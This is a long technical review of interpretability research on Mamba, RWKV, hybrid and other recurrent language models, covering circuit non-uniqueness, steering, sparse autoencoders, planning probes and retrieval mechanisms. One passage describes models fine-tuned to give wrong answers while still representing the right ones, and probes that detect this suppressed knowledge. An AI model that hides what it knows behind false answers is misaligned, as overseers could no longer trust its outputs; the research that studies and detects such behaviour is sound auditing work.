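Some of Mamba's step sizes become unusually large at boundary tokens, such as a newline or the marker that opens a text. A large step size overwrites old memory, so these tokens may act as a reset and an anchor for what follows. Transformers show a similar pattern, called the attention sink, in which many heads put most of their attention on the first token. The causes differ, because a head's attention weights must add up to one and so have to go somewhere even when no token is useful, whereas Mamba's step sizes have no such constraint.

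Jiang and Zhang measured each head's raw step-size signal at four kinds of token and compared it with the head's usual level. They labelled a head a specialist if it responded strongly to the opening marker and to none of the other three. In the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2, 254 heads qualified, about 5% of the total, and these form set A in the table. Set B contains the 254 heads with the strongest activation, very few of which are also in set A.

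They then silenced the output of each set and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the first eight tokens after the opening marker, and at predicting newlines. For comparison, they silenced 30 random sets of the same size. The table shows how much more loss, in nats, silencing each set caused on Wikipedia articles than silencing the random sets. A negative number means silencing the heads did less harm than silencing random ones.

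| Heads silenced | 1.3B, start of text | 1.3B, newlines | 2.7B, start of text | 2.7B, newlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 0.81 | 1.76 | 1.70 | 6.79 |
| Set B | 3.22 | 8.24 | 2.40 | 7.34 |
| Only the shared heads (11 or 13) | 1.02 | 1.21 | 1.26 | 3.40 |
| A without the shared heads | −1.11 | −1.29 | 0.82 | 6.58 |
| B without the shared heads | 2.01 | 3.53 | −0.16 | 1.68 |

A researcher who tested only set A would have found a clear effect and could easily have claimed to have found the circuit for the state sink. Testing only set B would have led to the same claim about mostly different heads. The shared heads have a large effect for their number, but they don't account for all of the damage. In every column, at least one of the sets still does more damage than random heads when the shared heads are excluded.

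The heads matter for more than the first few words. Jiang and Zhang hid a piece of information in a text of 1,024 tokens and tested whether the model could retrieve it. The intact 2.7-billion-parameter model succeeded in all 30 trials, and with set A silenced it failed in all 30. It still succeeded in all 30 when they silenced the same number of other heads with strong step-size signals. In the original Mamba, silencing either the specialist channels or the other strong ones reduced retrieval to zero, so retrieval there does not depend on the specialist channels alone, although that model had looked simpler in the loss tests.

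Similar activity did not reliably indicate similar function. A much larger group of Mamba-2 heads, about a third of the total in the bigger model, responded to both opening markers and newlines. Their responses to the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, but random heads matched for number and depth reached 0.82 to 0.86. Silencing this group did not reproduce the effects of silencing the specialists.

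Even the definition of the state sink is unsettled. Jiang and Zhang had predicted that the units picked out by at least three of four other measures would overlap with theirs by more than 40%. The actual overlap was 7% to 15%, compared with about 5% by chance. Some effects also depended on the text. On Wikipedia articles, silencing the specialists in the larger model raised the loss on newlines by about 7 nats more than silencing random heads did. On a more varied collection, the difference was only 1.6 nats.

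### What it takes to claim the mechanism

Two sets of heads that both do damage when silenced may belong to the same mechanism. The last two rows of the table support this reading. Without the heads they share, both sets still do more damage than random heads only for newlines in the larger model. In the other three columns, one of the sets appears to owe its effect to the shared heads. The results therefore support one larger mechanism, of which each selection method found a part, more than two complete ones. Jiang and Zhang reach a similar conclusion, describing the causal effect as spread across overlapping sets that no single method recovers in full.

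A successful knockout is not enough to show that a researcher has found the mechanism. Jiang and Zhang propose a quick check, which is to select heads by a second method and then silence those that only one of the two methods found. If those heads matter, the first set was incomplete. A stronger claim would also need a sufficiency test, which checks whether the selected parts can perform the task with the rest of the model switched off.

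An engineer who repairs a fault in one set of heads may leave it intact in another, and a safety auditor who finds nothing wrong in the located circuit has not ruled out a second route to the same behaviour. A hallucination may also not have a single root cause, which complicates Hasani's claim that engineers can trace it to one. In the 19-neuron driving controller, a researcher could check for other routes by switching off every possible subset of neurons, since there are only 524,288. The larger Mamba-2 has 5,120 heads, too many to test every subset.

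### Transformer circuits have the same problem

Jiang and Zhang ran part of their analysis on four Pythia transformers. Silencing heads that attend to the opening marker did clear damage there too, but few heads responded to two kinds of boundary token, and silencing those had almost no effect. They suspect that Mamba-2 spreads the work more widely because all the channels in a head share one step size. But they tested Pythia for only one kind of overlap, and other researchers have found plenty of non-uniqueness in transformers.

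The clearest case comes from the name task in GPT-2. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for a small set of connections that could do the task with all the others set to zero. They then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections. The first set had 1,158 connections and the second 1,289. Each set was enough to produce the right name every time, yet they shared only 96 connections. Because the experiment tested whether each set was sufficient, it supports the idea of alternative mechanisms more directly than the Mamba-2 knockouts do. The two sets also differ from the backup heads found earlier in GPT-2, which become active mainly after someone disables the usual ones.

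A powerful search may find a set of connections that works in isolation but that the full model hardly uses. Chen and colleagues have evidence against this, since removing either set from the full model reduced accuracy to about 46%, no better than guessing between two names. But they also found a set of just three connections that did the task well, and could find good replacements after ruling out any one of the three. A test that three connections can pass may be too easy to identify the mechanism behind a model's normal behaviour.

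Circuits can also look different but work the same way. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, varying only how common the words were. The circuits differed from one another, even when the search was repeated with equally common words. But they mostly worked on each other's inputs, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of them recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The team also found that a common shortcut, keeping all of each selected component's outgoing connections instead of only the selected ones, raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Silencing whole heads, as in the Mamba-2 experiments, is similarly coarse.

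Some transformer circuits are also not specific to their task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits for six tasks in five models. When the circuits consisted of whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, disabling a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task about as much as disabling another task's circuit. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific but varied more within a task. Even a single task may not have a single mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for variants of the same task, such as the name task with different sentence structures. In all three models tested, some pairs of variants had circuits that could not explain the model's behaviour on each other's variant.

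## Reading and steering the hidden state of recurrent networks

A recurrent model's memory appears easier to inspect than a transformer's because all of it sits in a hidden state of fixed size. An engineer looking for a plan or a suppressed fact would have only one place to search.

Mamba's hidden state has a fixed size, but it is large. The 130-million-parameter model has 24 layers of 1,536 channels, and each channel's state holds 16 numbers, for a total of 589,824. Pythia-160M, a transformer of similar size, stores 18,432 numbers per token, so its memory becomes larger than Mamba's only after 32 tokens. Each entry in the transformer's memory belongs to a known position in the text, while Mamba's state adds all the tokens together. The fixed size may or may not make Mamba's state easier to interpret despite this mixing.

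### Transformer tools on Mamba and RWKV

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three tools from transformer research on Mamba and RWKV, two families of recurrent language models. They expected the compressed state to make these models easier to steer.

The steering method starts with pairs of prompts that contain a two-option question. One prompt ends with the answer that shows a certain behaviour, such as an instinct for survival, and the other ends with the opposite answer. The steering vector is the model's average internal vector for the prompts that show the behaviour minus its average for the others. Adding a multiple of this vector while the model runs should make the behaviour more likely.

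The fairest comparison is between Mamba 2.8B and BTLM 3B, a transformer pretrained on the same dataset. Across seven behaviours, steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, and it had almost no effect on some behaviours, such as sycophancy. Among larger models, the 7-billion-parameter RWKV responded less than Llama 2 on some behaviours, but more predictably. The recurrent models therefore did not respond more strongly to steering than the transformers did.

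Paulo and colleagues also calculated steering vectors from the hidden state itself, and adding these vectors worked in both Mamba and RWKV. Combining them with ordinary steering vectors increased the effect slightly, but the total was less than the sum of the two separate effects, perhaps because ordinary steering already changes the state.

Steering through the state is convenient because the model carries the change forward. The team added ordinary steering vectors at every token, but could add a state vector once, just before the response. When they added half the difference between the states for "Use French" and "Write in English", RWKV wrote its story about dogs in French. Adding a vector too strongly can ruin the output. A vector for the style of a text message produced a message with hashtags at strength 1, but at strength 2 the whole story was "U ok?" These are individual examples,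 and the paper doesn't report how often such edits succeed.

The second tool, the tuned lens, predicts the next token from the vector at a middle layer. It applies a linear adjustment trained for that layer, then the model's usual output step. As in transformers, the predictions improved steadily with depth. In Mamba's earliest layers, the lens mostly recovered the input token, because these Mamba models use the same table of token vectors for input and output.

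To test for suppressed knowledge, the team fine-tuned Mamba 2.8B and BTLM on 11 tasks to answer correctly if the prompt mentioned Alice and wrongly if it mentioned Bob. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a network's internal values, on easy questions with Alice in the prompt and tested them on hard questions with Bob in the prompt. The best probing method scored 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on BTLM, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so both models still represented the right answer while giving the wrong one.

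Other probes gave Mamba a larger lead, but the evidence for a general advantage is weak. With logistic regression, Mamba scored 0.76 and BTLM 0.69, and nearly half of that gap came from the multiplication task. For another method, the summary lists 0.52 for BTLM, but the detailed results average 0.71. The 0.52 looks like a copying error, because it is BTLM's score on the last task. A detector that flagged the Bob prompts as unusual did slightly better on BTLM than on Mamba.

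The tuned lens and the probes read the vector that passes from layer to layer, which transformers also have. Their success on Mamba is useful to engineers, but only the state-steering experiment tested the memory that distinguishes these models from transformers.

### Shared features

A single entry in a layer's vector often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them by rewriting the vector x as a sum of a few learned directions:

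f = ReLU(Wx + b), x ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each fᵢ is the strength of one feature, and dᵢ is the direction that feature adds. Training penalises activity, so most features are zero for any given token. Researchers hope that each active feature has one meaning.

Wang, Ge and colleagues at Fudan University used this method in *Towards Universality* (2024) to compare Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M. They trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on the output of each layer in both models, then ran both models on a million tokens of web text. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most strongly. To see how much difference to expect even without a change in architecture, they repeated this with a Pythia model trained from another random seed, and with a second set of autoencoders on the original Pythia.

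| Pythia-160M compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba-130M | 0.74 |
| Pythia-160M trained from another random seed | 0.76 |
| The same Pythia-160M, with new autoencoders | 0.81 |

Changing the architecture lowered the average by only 0.02 more than changing the seed. More than 30% of Pythia's features had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. Individual neurons, unlike features, showed almost no similarity. A repeat with RWKV supported the same conclusion.

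The near-perfect matches are mostly simple features that respond to one token, such as a punctuation mark, which any model trained on the same text might learn. More complex features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. The second Pythia is a good control for the simple features, since they raise its average too, but Mamba has twice as many layers, so it offered twice as many candidates for each match. The Fudan team also warns that autoencoders capture only some of a model's features, and the rare ones they miss may differ more between models.

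Matching features tended to appear at the same relative depth, so a feature in layer 6 of Pythia's 12 layers usually matched one near layer 12 of Mamba's 24. This pattern may not extend to larger models. Jiang and Zhang found that in the 130-million-parameter Mamba, 76% of the channels in the first layer responded specifically to the start of a text. In the 2.8-billion-parameter version, 10% did, and such channels were concentrated in another layer.

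Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, report much closer agreement, with 99.98% of Mamba-130M's features "aligned" with one in Pythia-70M. They measured overlap by dividing the number of tokens on which both features are active by the number on which at least one is. They counted any overlap above 0.35 as aligned, a threshold they chose after seeing the results, and the highest overlap for any pair was only 0.41. They did not compare these overlaps with what chance would produce. Two unrelated features that were each active on 57% of tokens would overlap by 0.4, so the 99.98% figure is weak evidence of agreement unless we know how often the features are active.

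Nagaraj and colleagues also describe a Mamba feature that responded to slashes in web addresses, hyphens in school grades and some foreign capitals, while its closest match in Pythia responded only to line breaks after times in tables. They suggest that Mamba's limited state forces it to combine unrelated things, but acknowledge that a difference in autoencoder size complicates the comparison. Mamba's autoencoder had 12,288 features and Pythia's had 32,768, and a smaller autoencoder has to combine more things whatever the architecture.

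### Decoding what a token writes to memory

An autoencoder trained on layer outputs doesn't show what a model has put into its memory. Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, built one for the recurrent state itself, working mainly on Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in the Qwen3.5 hybrid models. Its state is a matrix S, which each token updates as follows:

Sₜ = αₜ(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ

The vector v is the content the token stores, and k works like an address. The forget gate α fades the old state, the term in brackets erases some of what was stored at that address, and β sets the strength of both the erasing and the writing. A later token retrieves the content with a query vector q.

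Each feature in Young's autoencoder is a matrix of the same form as kvᵀ, so it can replace one token's write. Young tested this replacement in the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, and at 92.4% of 4,851 positions it changed the model's final predictions less than deleting the write did. The same was true at 88.1% of positions in a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2. The features therefore capture part of what each model stores, in a form the model can still use.

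Young also derived a formula for the effect of a small added write on the score of a later token:

change in score ≈ G × (match between the write's address and q) × (match between its content and the token's output vector)

G is the product of all the forget gates since the write, so the effect halves if half of the memory has faded. For eight features in Qwen3.5, the formula explained a median of 98% of the variation in the measured effects. It was less reliable when Young used it to choose edits that would promote particular tokens. The score moved in the predicted direction 84.6% of the time, but the predicted and actual sizes of the change had a correlation of only 0.16.

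Larger edits could change the model's output. Young picked tokens that the model had initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th and wrote the chosen direction into three successive positions at three times the normal strength. The tokens then appeared in all 300 continuations, up from a third. The method failed in all 900 trials with other kinds of target, so its overall success rate was 25%.

The method also failed on the larger, 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. Replacement beat deletion only 48% of the time, although the autoencoder reconstructed the state more accurately than in the smaller model. Young concludes that accurate reconstruction and usable writes become separate goals at that size. Neither the score formula nor the edits worked for Mamba-2. Even where the method works, its features are not a unique list of the memory's contents, because autoencoders trained from different random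 seeds shared fewer than 1% of their specific features.

### Steering a bottleneck in Mamba

In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (February 2026), Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues take the opposite view to Hasani's, describing state-space models as more opaque than transformers because they lack the explicit neurons that transformer researchers usually study. They propose a way to find the parts of Mamba that limit its performance and improve them without retraining.

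They first looked for a possible bottleneck layer in the 130-million-parameter Mamba. They split each layer's weights into simpler components and measured how evenly the model used them. Layer 20 stood out on this measure, and disabling it changed the model's predictions far more than disabling layer 19 or 21. Much of the effect came from a learned constant that helps set Mamba's step size, and therefore how long the layer retains information.

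Next they looked within the layer for "delta-sensitive subspaces", activations that vary strongly with the step size. They found 668 among the layer's 768 activations, then set each to zero in turn and measured how well the model still predicted text. They multiplied the 435 most important by 5 and another 155 by 2. The method therefore amplifies 77% of the layer, which is hard to reconcile with a narrow bottleneck.

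Sunku Mohan and colleagues report that steering improved performance by an average of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks. They tuned the settings on general text rather than on the benchmarks. On a set of long-context tests, steering raised the average score of the 130-million-parameter Mamba from 72.6% to 78.3%. The 2.8-billion-parameter version gained less, rising from 85.1% to 86.8%.

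Some of the other results are inconsistent. The paper reports an average improvement of 23.32% for Mamba but a largest improvement of 17.5%, which is possible only if the two figures use different units. It reports the largest improvement on IFEval, a test of following instructions. But in the experiment comparing layers, steering layer 20 left IFEval accuracy unchanged at 72.5%, and steering the neighbouring layers lowered it to between 59% and 69%. That experiment supports the claim that layer 20 is the safest layer to steer, but not that steering it improves accuracy.

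The team also trained a modified model, Stable-Mamba, to check that the bottleneck was real. At 130 million parameters, it averaged 81.7% on the same long-context tests. But they made seven changes at once, including altering the time scales and gates and adding a form of attention, and lacked the computing power to test each one separately. The improvement therefore can't confirm that the bottleneck was the problem. They also say it is unclear whether the approach would work on very large models or on tasks such as large-scale reasoning.

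Even if the gains hold up, they would show that engineers can improve a state-space layer without understanding its contents. The method doesn't identify what information the amplified activations carry, so it helps engineers control the layer more than interpret it.

### A network that stores its plans

The most complete account of a recurrent network's memory comes from a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a network with 1.29 million parameters, about 1,200 times as many as the 19-neuron driving controller has. Its three recurrent layers are a version of the LSTM that uses convolutions, and the network runs all three layers three times before each move.

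Each layer's memory holds 6,400 numbers, arranged as a stack of 10-by-10 maps of the board. The team trained linear probes to predict from this memory which way each box would later move, and the probes were more than 90% accurate up to 50 steps ahead. The team then edited the memory to make the probe predict a different direction. In the best case, which counted any direction that didn't ruin the level, the network changed its move accordingly 82.5% of the time. A similar probe predicted the player's own path fairly well, but using it to edit the memory changed the network's behaviour only 20.7% of the time.

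The probes also helped explain why the network sometimes walks in circles before pushing a box. Its stored plan changes 60% faster during these cycles than at other times, and the team concluded that the network circles to get more time to compute.

A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues read the plan without probes (*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, 2025). They inspected all 96 channels of the hidden state and identified 59 as "path channels". For example, one channel is active on the squares from which a box will later move right. Wiping these channels' memory at each step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. There are more path channels than other channels, but wiping a random 37 of them still caused a drop of 41.3%.

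Editing the channels for box and player movement changed the next move as intended 88.1% of the time. For player movement alone, the rate was 53.2%, up from 20.7% with the old probe. The probes had also given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan.

The researchers could also explain how the network builds the plan. Its weights start short path segments at the boxes and targets, then extend them one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a path and erase it. If two routes remain, the more active one suppresses the other. When the researchers removed the connections behind this competition, both routes stayed active. When they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, the network solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

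Taufeeque and colleagues say they "partially reverse-engineer" the network, and they could not label 21 of its 96 channels. They analyzed one trained network in detail, though they found the same main mechanisms in four others. The 2024 study tentatively concluded that the network doesn't compare alternative plans, but the later work on competing routes at least partly overturns that conclusion.

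This example shows that people can read a recurrent memory well enough to predict the effects of changing it. But this is unusually easy with this network because its memory has the same layout as the board, so a researcher can place a channel over the puzzle and see what it marks. A language model's state has no such layout, and neither do the 19 neurons of the driving controller.

### Memory stored by magnitude

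Linear probes and steering vectors both assume that a network represents each piece of information as a direction in its hidden state. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes small networks that break this assumption. The networks were GRUs trained to read up to nine random symbols, from a set of 30, and then repeat them. Even the smallest, with 48 numbers in its hidden state, repeated 95% of sequences perfectly.

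The researchers first assumed that each position in the sequence had its own set of directions. They searched for these directions, replaced one sequence's values along them with another's, and checked whether the network repeated the intended mixture of the two. They also looked for pairs of neighbouring symbols. Both methods failed completely on the smallest networks. The table shows how often each kind of edit produced exactly the intended sequence.

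| Size of hidden state | Directions for single symbols | Directions for pairs | Magnitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The edits in the last column assume that a symbol has the same direction wherever it appears and a size that depends on its position. The digits of a decimal number work similarly. If the symbols are 7, 3 and 5 and each position counts for a tenth as much as the one before, the memory holds 7 + 0.3 + 0.05 = 7.35. The network outputs the largest part, 7, then receives that output as its next input, so it can subtract the 7 and read the 3. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off each layer to reach the next.

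A linear probe can't read the last digit of 7.35 directly, because its output can only rise or fall steadily as the stored number grows, while the last digit cycles from 0 to 9. In the 64-number GRU, both a linear probe and a small nonlinear network failed to decode the sequence in one step, but a probe that removed the symbols one by one decoded it with 98% accuracy.

The researchers found the scheme by looking at the GRU's gates. In the small networks, all the gates closed gradually and together, which shrank each new symbol a little more than the last. In the largest network, different gates shut sharply at different times, giving each position its own part of the state. Small networks probably use magnitudes because they lack room to give each position its own part. Thirty symbols in nine positions would need 270 distinguishable directions in a state of only 48 or 64 numbers.

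This kind of storage suits a list the network recalls in order, but not a memory from which it must retrieve any item at any time. The researchers did not test whether state-space models or transformers also use it. They suspect large language models might, since those models also have to fit a huge number of features into relatively small vectors.

The result gives auditors less reason to conclude from a failed probe that a hidden state lacks a fact, because the network may store the fact in a way the probe can't detect. In this task the standard tools also worked worst on the smallest networks, which we might expect to be the easiest to read. Plotting the activity of one neuron at a time, as Hasani did with the driving controller, could miss such storage too, although lane keeping hardly requires a network to memorise a sequence.

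## Where hybrid models look things up

A recurrent model has to store information before a later question shows which parts matter. Key-value recall is a simple test of this. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) gave models a short dictionary, such as present:50, institute:0, scallops:84 and neuropsychiatry:67, then asked for the value of "scallops".

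Attention makes this lookup easy because every earlier token still has its own place in memory. The model can compare the question with each entry and copy the value from the one that matches. A state-space layer combines all the pairs into one fixed-size state before the question arrives. Four pairs fit, but with hundreds, the stored values fade and interfere with one another. Hybrid models keep some attention layers largely for this reason. If those layers do all the long-range lookups, someone tracing an answer has fewer layers to search.

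### Gather heads and aggregate heads

Bick and colleagues found the lookup mechanism by removing parts of Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer transformer, and testing it on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The model has to answer with a letter, so it must both know the answer and find the letter that labels it. They removed layers one at a time, starting from the end. Scores on six tests of general knowledge fell steadily, but the MMLU score held up until they removed one particular layer, then dropped sharply.

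They kept the shortest model that still worked and switched off individual heads in its last two layers. With only one head left in each of those layers, the model scored 66% on MMLU. Removing either head lowered the score to about 25%, the score expected from guessing, while the knowledge score stayed at 39%.

The first, a gather head, collects the content of each answer option into the vector at the line break after that option. The second, an aggregate head, works at the end of the prompt and gives most weight to the line break after the correct option. To test this account, the researchers blocked all the connections in these heads that it didn't require, and they report no loss of accuracy. They found the same two steps in Falcon-Mamba-7B, a pure Mamba model, and in Llamba-8B, a Mamba-2 model trained to imitate Llama-3.1-8B. These models needed more heads, and their hidden-attention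 maps were blurrier, with some weight on neighbouring tokens.

The drop from 66% to 25% was measured in a shortened model, which may have lost its backups. In the full Llama, with 20 pairs in the dictionary, recall fell from 85.6% to 76% without the gather head and to 62% without the aggregate head. The paper's ranking of the 50 most important heads for this task in the full model includes neither, although a score of 62% would put the aggregate head sixth. Differences in the prompt might explain the discrepancy, since Bick and colleagues found that adding a single space at the end of the prompt made individual heads matter much less, perhaps because the model then spread the work more widely.

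For a broader test, the researchers disabled each full model's most important recall heads. The table gives scores in percent before and after they disabled 30 of these heads. In the hybrid, Zamba2-7B, they disabled only attention heads.

| Model | Type | MMLU | School mathematics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Transformer | 68.1 → 38.7 | 27.3 → 7.8 | 68.5 → 64.4 |
| Llamba-8B | Mamba-2 | 60.7 → 58.1 | – | 69.1 → 68.2 |
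| Zamba2-7B | Hybrid | 65.1 → 54.0 | 60.5 → 18.4 | 70.6 → 67.3 |

The transformer's lookups depend on a small group of heads that researchers can find and switch off. Llamba-8B, a state-space model, seems to spread the same job over many weak heads, so there is no comparable group to examine. In this respect, the transformer is easier to inspect. The difference is less clear at a smaller size, because the 3-billion-parameter Llamba lost ten points on MMLU after researchers disabled ten heads.

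### How hybrids divide the work

In Zamba2-7B, which has six Mamba-2 layers for every attention layer, Bick and colleagues stopped nine attention heads from passing information to the last token. The model's MMLU score fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while its general knowledge score stayed at about 70%. They also built a version of Llamba-8B by training each Mamba-2 layer separately to imitate the matching Llama layer. It came close to Llama on general knowledge (64% against 69%) but not on MMLU (33% against 67%). Putting the original attention back in layer 17 alone raised the MMLU score to 50%, and restoring one of that layer's heads raised it to 44%.

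Other hybrids show a similar concentration. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) describes a model that keeps 20 attention heads from a small Llama and replaces the other 492 with state-space heads. Eleven of the 20 were critical for retrieval, compared with 5 of the 492. The researchers had chosen those 20 for their importance to retrieval in the original Llama, which partly explains the result. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, switched off attention in RecurrentGemma and Jamba, two other hybrid families, and retrieval fell to 0%. Keeping 15% of the attention heads was enough for near-perfect retrieval. They concluded that retrieval in these models depends only on attention.

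That conclusion is too strong. Switching off attention shows that a lookup needs it, but the other layers may also contribute. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, studied Qwen3.5-9B, which has three recurrent layers for every attention layer. They wrote pairs of prompts that contained the same eight-entry dictionary but asked about different keys. They then copied the output of three recurrent layers at the last token of one prompt into the other. In 99% of cases, the model answered the question from the first prompt. Further tests showed that these layers mainly shape the query, the vector that the next attention layer compares with the dictionary entries. The recurrent layers therefore help determine which entry the model looks up, and the attention layer retrieves it.

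Zeng and colleagues would have missed this if they had only removed the same three layers and measured accuracy, which stayed at 100% because later attention layers made up for the loss. But in the next attention layer, the share of attention on the right entry fell from 83% to 6%. In the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, copying a single block of recurrent layers was never enough to redirect the answer, so the researchers had to copy several together.

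The query-building step is similar enough across recurrent designs that it can be moved between models. Zeng and colleagues replaced two blocks of Mamba-2 layers in a 7-billion-parameter Granite 4.0 model with the block from Qwen3.5-9B, using linear maps to translate between the two models' vectors. Granite then answered 94% of the questions correctly, compared with none when they removed its own blocks without replacing them.

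Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, found that some recurrent layers can also look things up. They asked models two-step questions, such as where the ball is if it belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden. In all 12 models they tested, the step from "Alice" to "garden" happened mostly in the attention layers. Several hybrids also have recurrent layers after the last attention layer. When the researchers edited the memory of those layers to swap Alice's location with another person's, the odds of Alice's new location rose by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7 in four of seven hybrids. The effect was too small to change the models' first choice in normal use, but someone who inspects only the attention layers of such a hybrid could miss part of a lookup.

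### Do Mamba and transformers use the same method?

Bick and colleagues concluded that transformers and state-space models retrieve information in essentially the same way, but *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) found clear differences. Arora, Rathi and colleagues trained small models on sequences such as A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C, where 3 should come next. They then corrupted the first C and restored the original internal vector at one position at a time, a form of activation patching.

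In the transformers, restoring the vector at the 3 brought back the right answer. The first layer had attached the C to the 3, so a later layer could find the 3 by looking for C. Researchers call this two-layer method induction. In Mamba, restoring the vector at the 3 had almost no effect, but restoring the vector at the final C brought back the right answer, which means a single layer had done both steps.

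Arora and colleagues then found two steps inside that layer after all. In most of the Mamba models that could do the task, the short convolution moved information about each key to the next key in the list, and the state-space step did the long-range lookup. Mamba couldn't learn the task when they removed the convolution or shortened it to a single token.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both describe a local step that joins related tokens, followed by a long-range step that finds the right one. They differ on which component joins the tokens and whether the process takes one layer or two. Bick and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the other team's use of shallow models and artificial tasks. The task does affect which method a model learns. Arora and colleagues also designed a harder test in which the distance between a key and its value could vary. In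 that test, Mamba models without a convolution learned the transformer's two-layer method and gave the right answer an average probability of up to 93%. An engineer therefore can't tell from the architecture alone which method a model uses.

Accuracy also depends on the kind of retrieval. According to *Retrievit* (2026), hybrids outperformed both pure types at retrieving n-grams (short runs of tokens), but transformers did best at retrieving by position.

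Mamba's convolution can also hurt its performance. Chen and colleagues had shown in experiments that small Mamba models bypass the state-space step. They also tested whether such models could match a sequence with its reverse, such as 28, 92, 37 with 37, 92, 28. Mamba learned the training examples perfectly but did no better than chance on new ones, while a transformer succeeded.

This is difficult because a convolution weights each position differently. With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the sequence 1, 2, 4 gives 2.8, but 4, 2, 1 gives 1.9. The state-space step receives only these weighted sums, so the two sequences are hard to recognise as related. Mamba could do the task once the researchers added position information and a route around the convolution. LFM2 may avoid this weakness because it adds each convolution block's output to the token's existing vector, so its attention layers also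 receive information that has not passed through the convolution.

### Storage space or timing?

Most researchers have blamed Mamba's poor recall on the fixed size of its state. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, tested a case in which size should hardly matter. They told the model whose phone number it would need before showing it a phonebook, so it only had to store one ten-digit number. Even so, an 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 did worse as the phonebook grew.

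Putting the word "target" in front of the right entry more than doubled the model's accuracy on long phonebooks. To find out why, Yarden and colleagues examined the step size, which controls both writing and erasing in Mamba's state. They copied the step sizes at the ten digits from the version with the extra word into the version without it. Accuracy rose almost to the level of the version with the word, and the reverse swap lowered it by a similar amount. Multiplying the step sizes at the right digits by a constant brought accuracy close to 100%. The state could therefore hold the number, but normally the model wrote it too weakly or later entries overwrote it.

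Yarden and colleagues propose timing as the explanation. Mamba calculates the step size from the current token's vector alone, so this vector must already encode that the entry is the wanted one. Using linear probes, they found that this information took nearly ten layers to become fully readable in the vector and several more to show up in the step sizes. By then, the signal had passed some of the layers that matter most for storing the number.

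Limited space may also be a cause. Accuracy still fell with length when the entry was marked, and a model that receives the question last has to store the whole phonebook. Bick and colleagues attribute the weakness of state-space heads to the fixed-size state, but a lack of space alone doesn't easily explain their MMLU results, since four short answer options take up very little space.

Hasani's plot of a liquid neuron's time constant did not show whether the network's output depended on it. In the phonebook experiment, Yarden and colleagues changed the equivalent quantity in a large language model and showed that the answer depended on it. But perturbing it had little effect in the heads that Jiang and Zhang selected, so its importance varies with the task and the part of the model.

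### How far back LFM2 and LFM3 can reach without global attention

Liquid AI relied on a similar division of labour when it designed LFM2. In its architecture search, it grouped state-space and linear-attention layers with the local ones because they are weak at retrieval. It concluded that once a few attention layers handle long-range retrieval, short convolutions are enough for the rest.

This design puts an exact limit on how far information can travel without attention. A convolution that covers k tokens reaches k − 1 tokens back, and stacking layers adds up their reach:

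reach = number of convolution layers × (k − 1)

LFM2-1.2B has ten convolution layers. Each covers three tokens, including the current one, so each adds two tokens of reach, and together they reach back 10 × 2 = 20 tokens. The feed-forward blocks add nothing, because they process each token separately. The same calculation works for the larger models, whatever the order of their layers. In LFM3, the five sliding-window attention layers each cover 256 tokens, so each adds 255.

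| Model | Reach of convolutions | Reach including sliding windows | Global attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-1.2B | 20 | – | 6 |
| LFM2-8B-A1B | 36 | – | 6 |
| LFM2-2.6B | 44 | – | 8 |
| LFM3-1.7B | 78 | 1,353 | 6 |

Information from further back must pass through at least one global attention layer. LFM2's context window is 32,768 tokens and LFM3's is about 256,000, so this applies to most of a long document.

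These are upper limits, and the practical reach is probably shorter. Without attention, a token in LFM2-1.2B could affect the position 20 tokens later only if each of the ten convolutions carried its information forward the maximum two positions. If every convolution averaged its three tokens, the token's share after ten layers would be (1/3)¹⁰, or about one part in 59,000.

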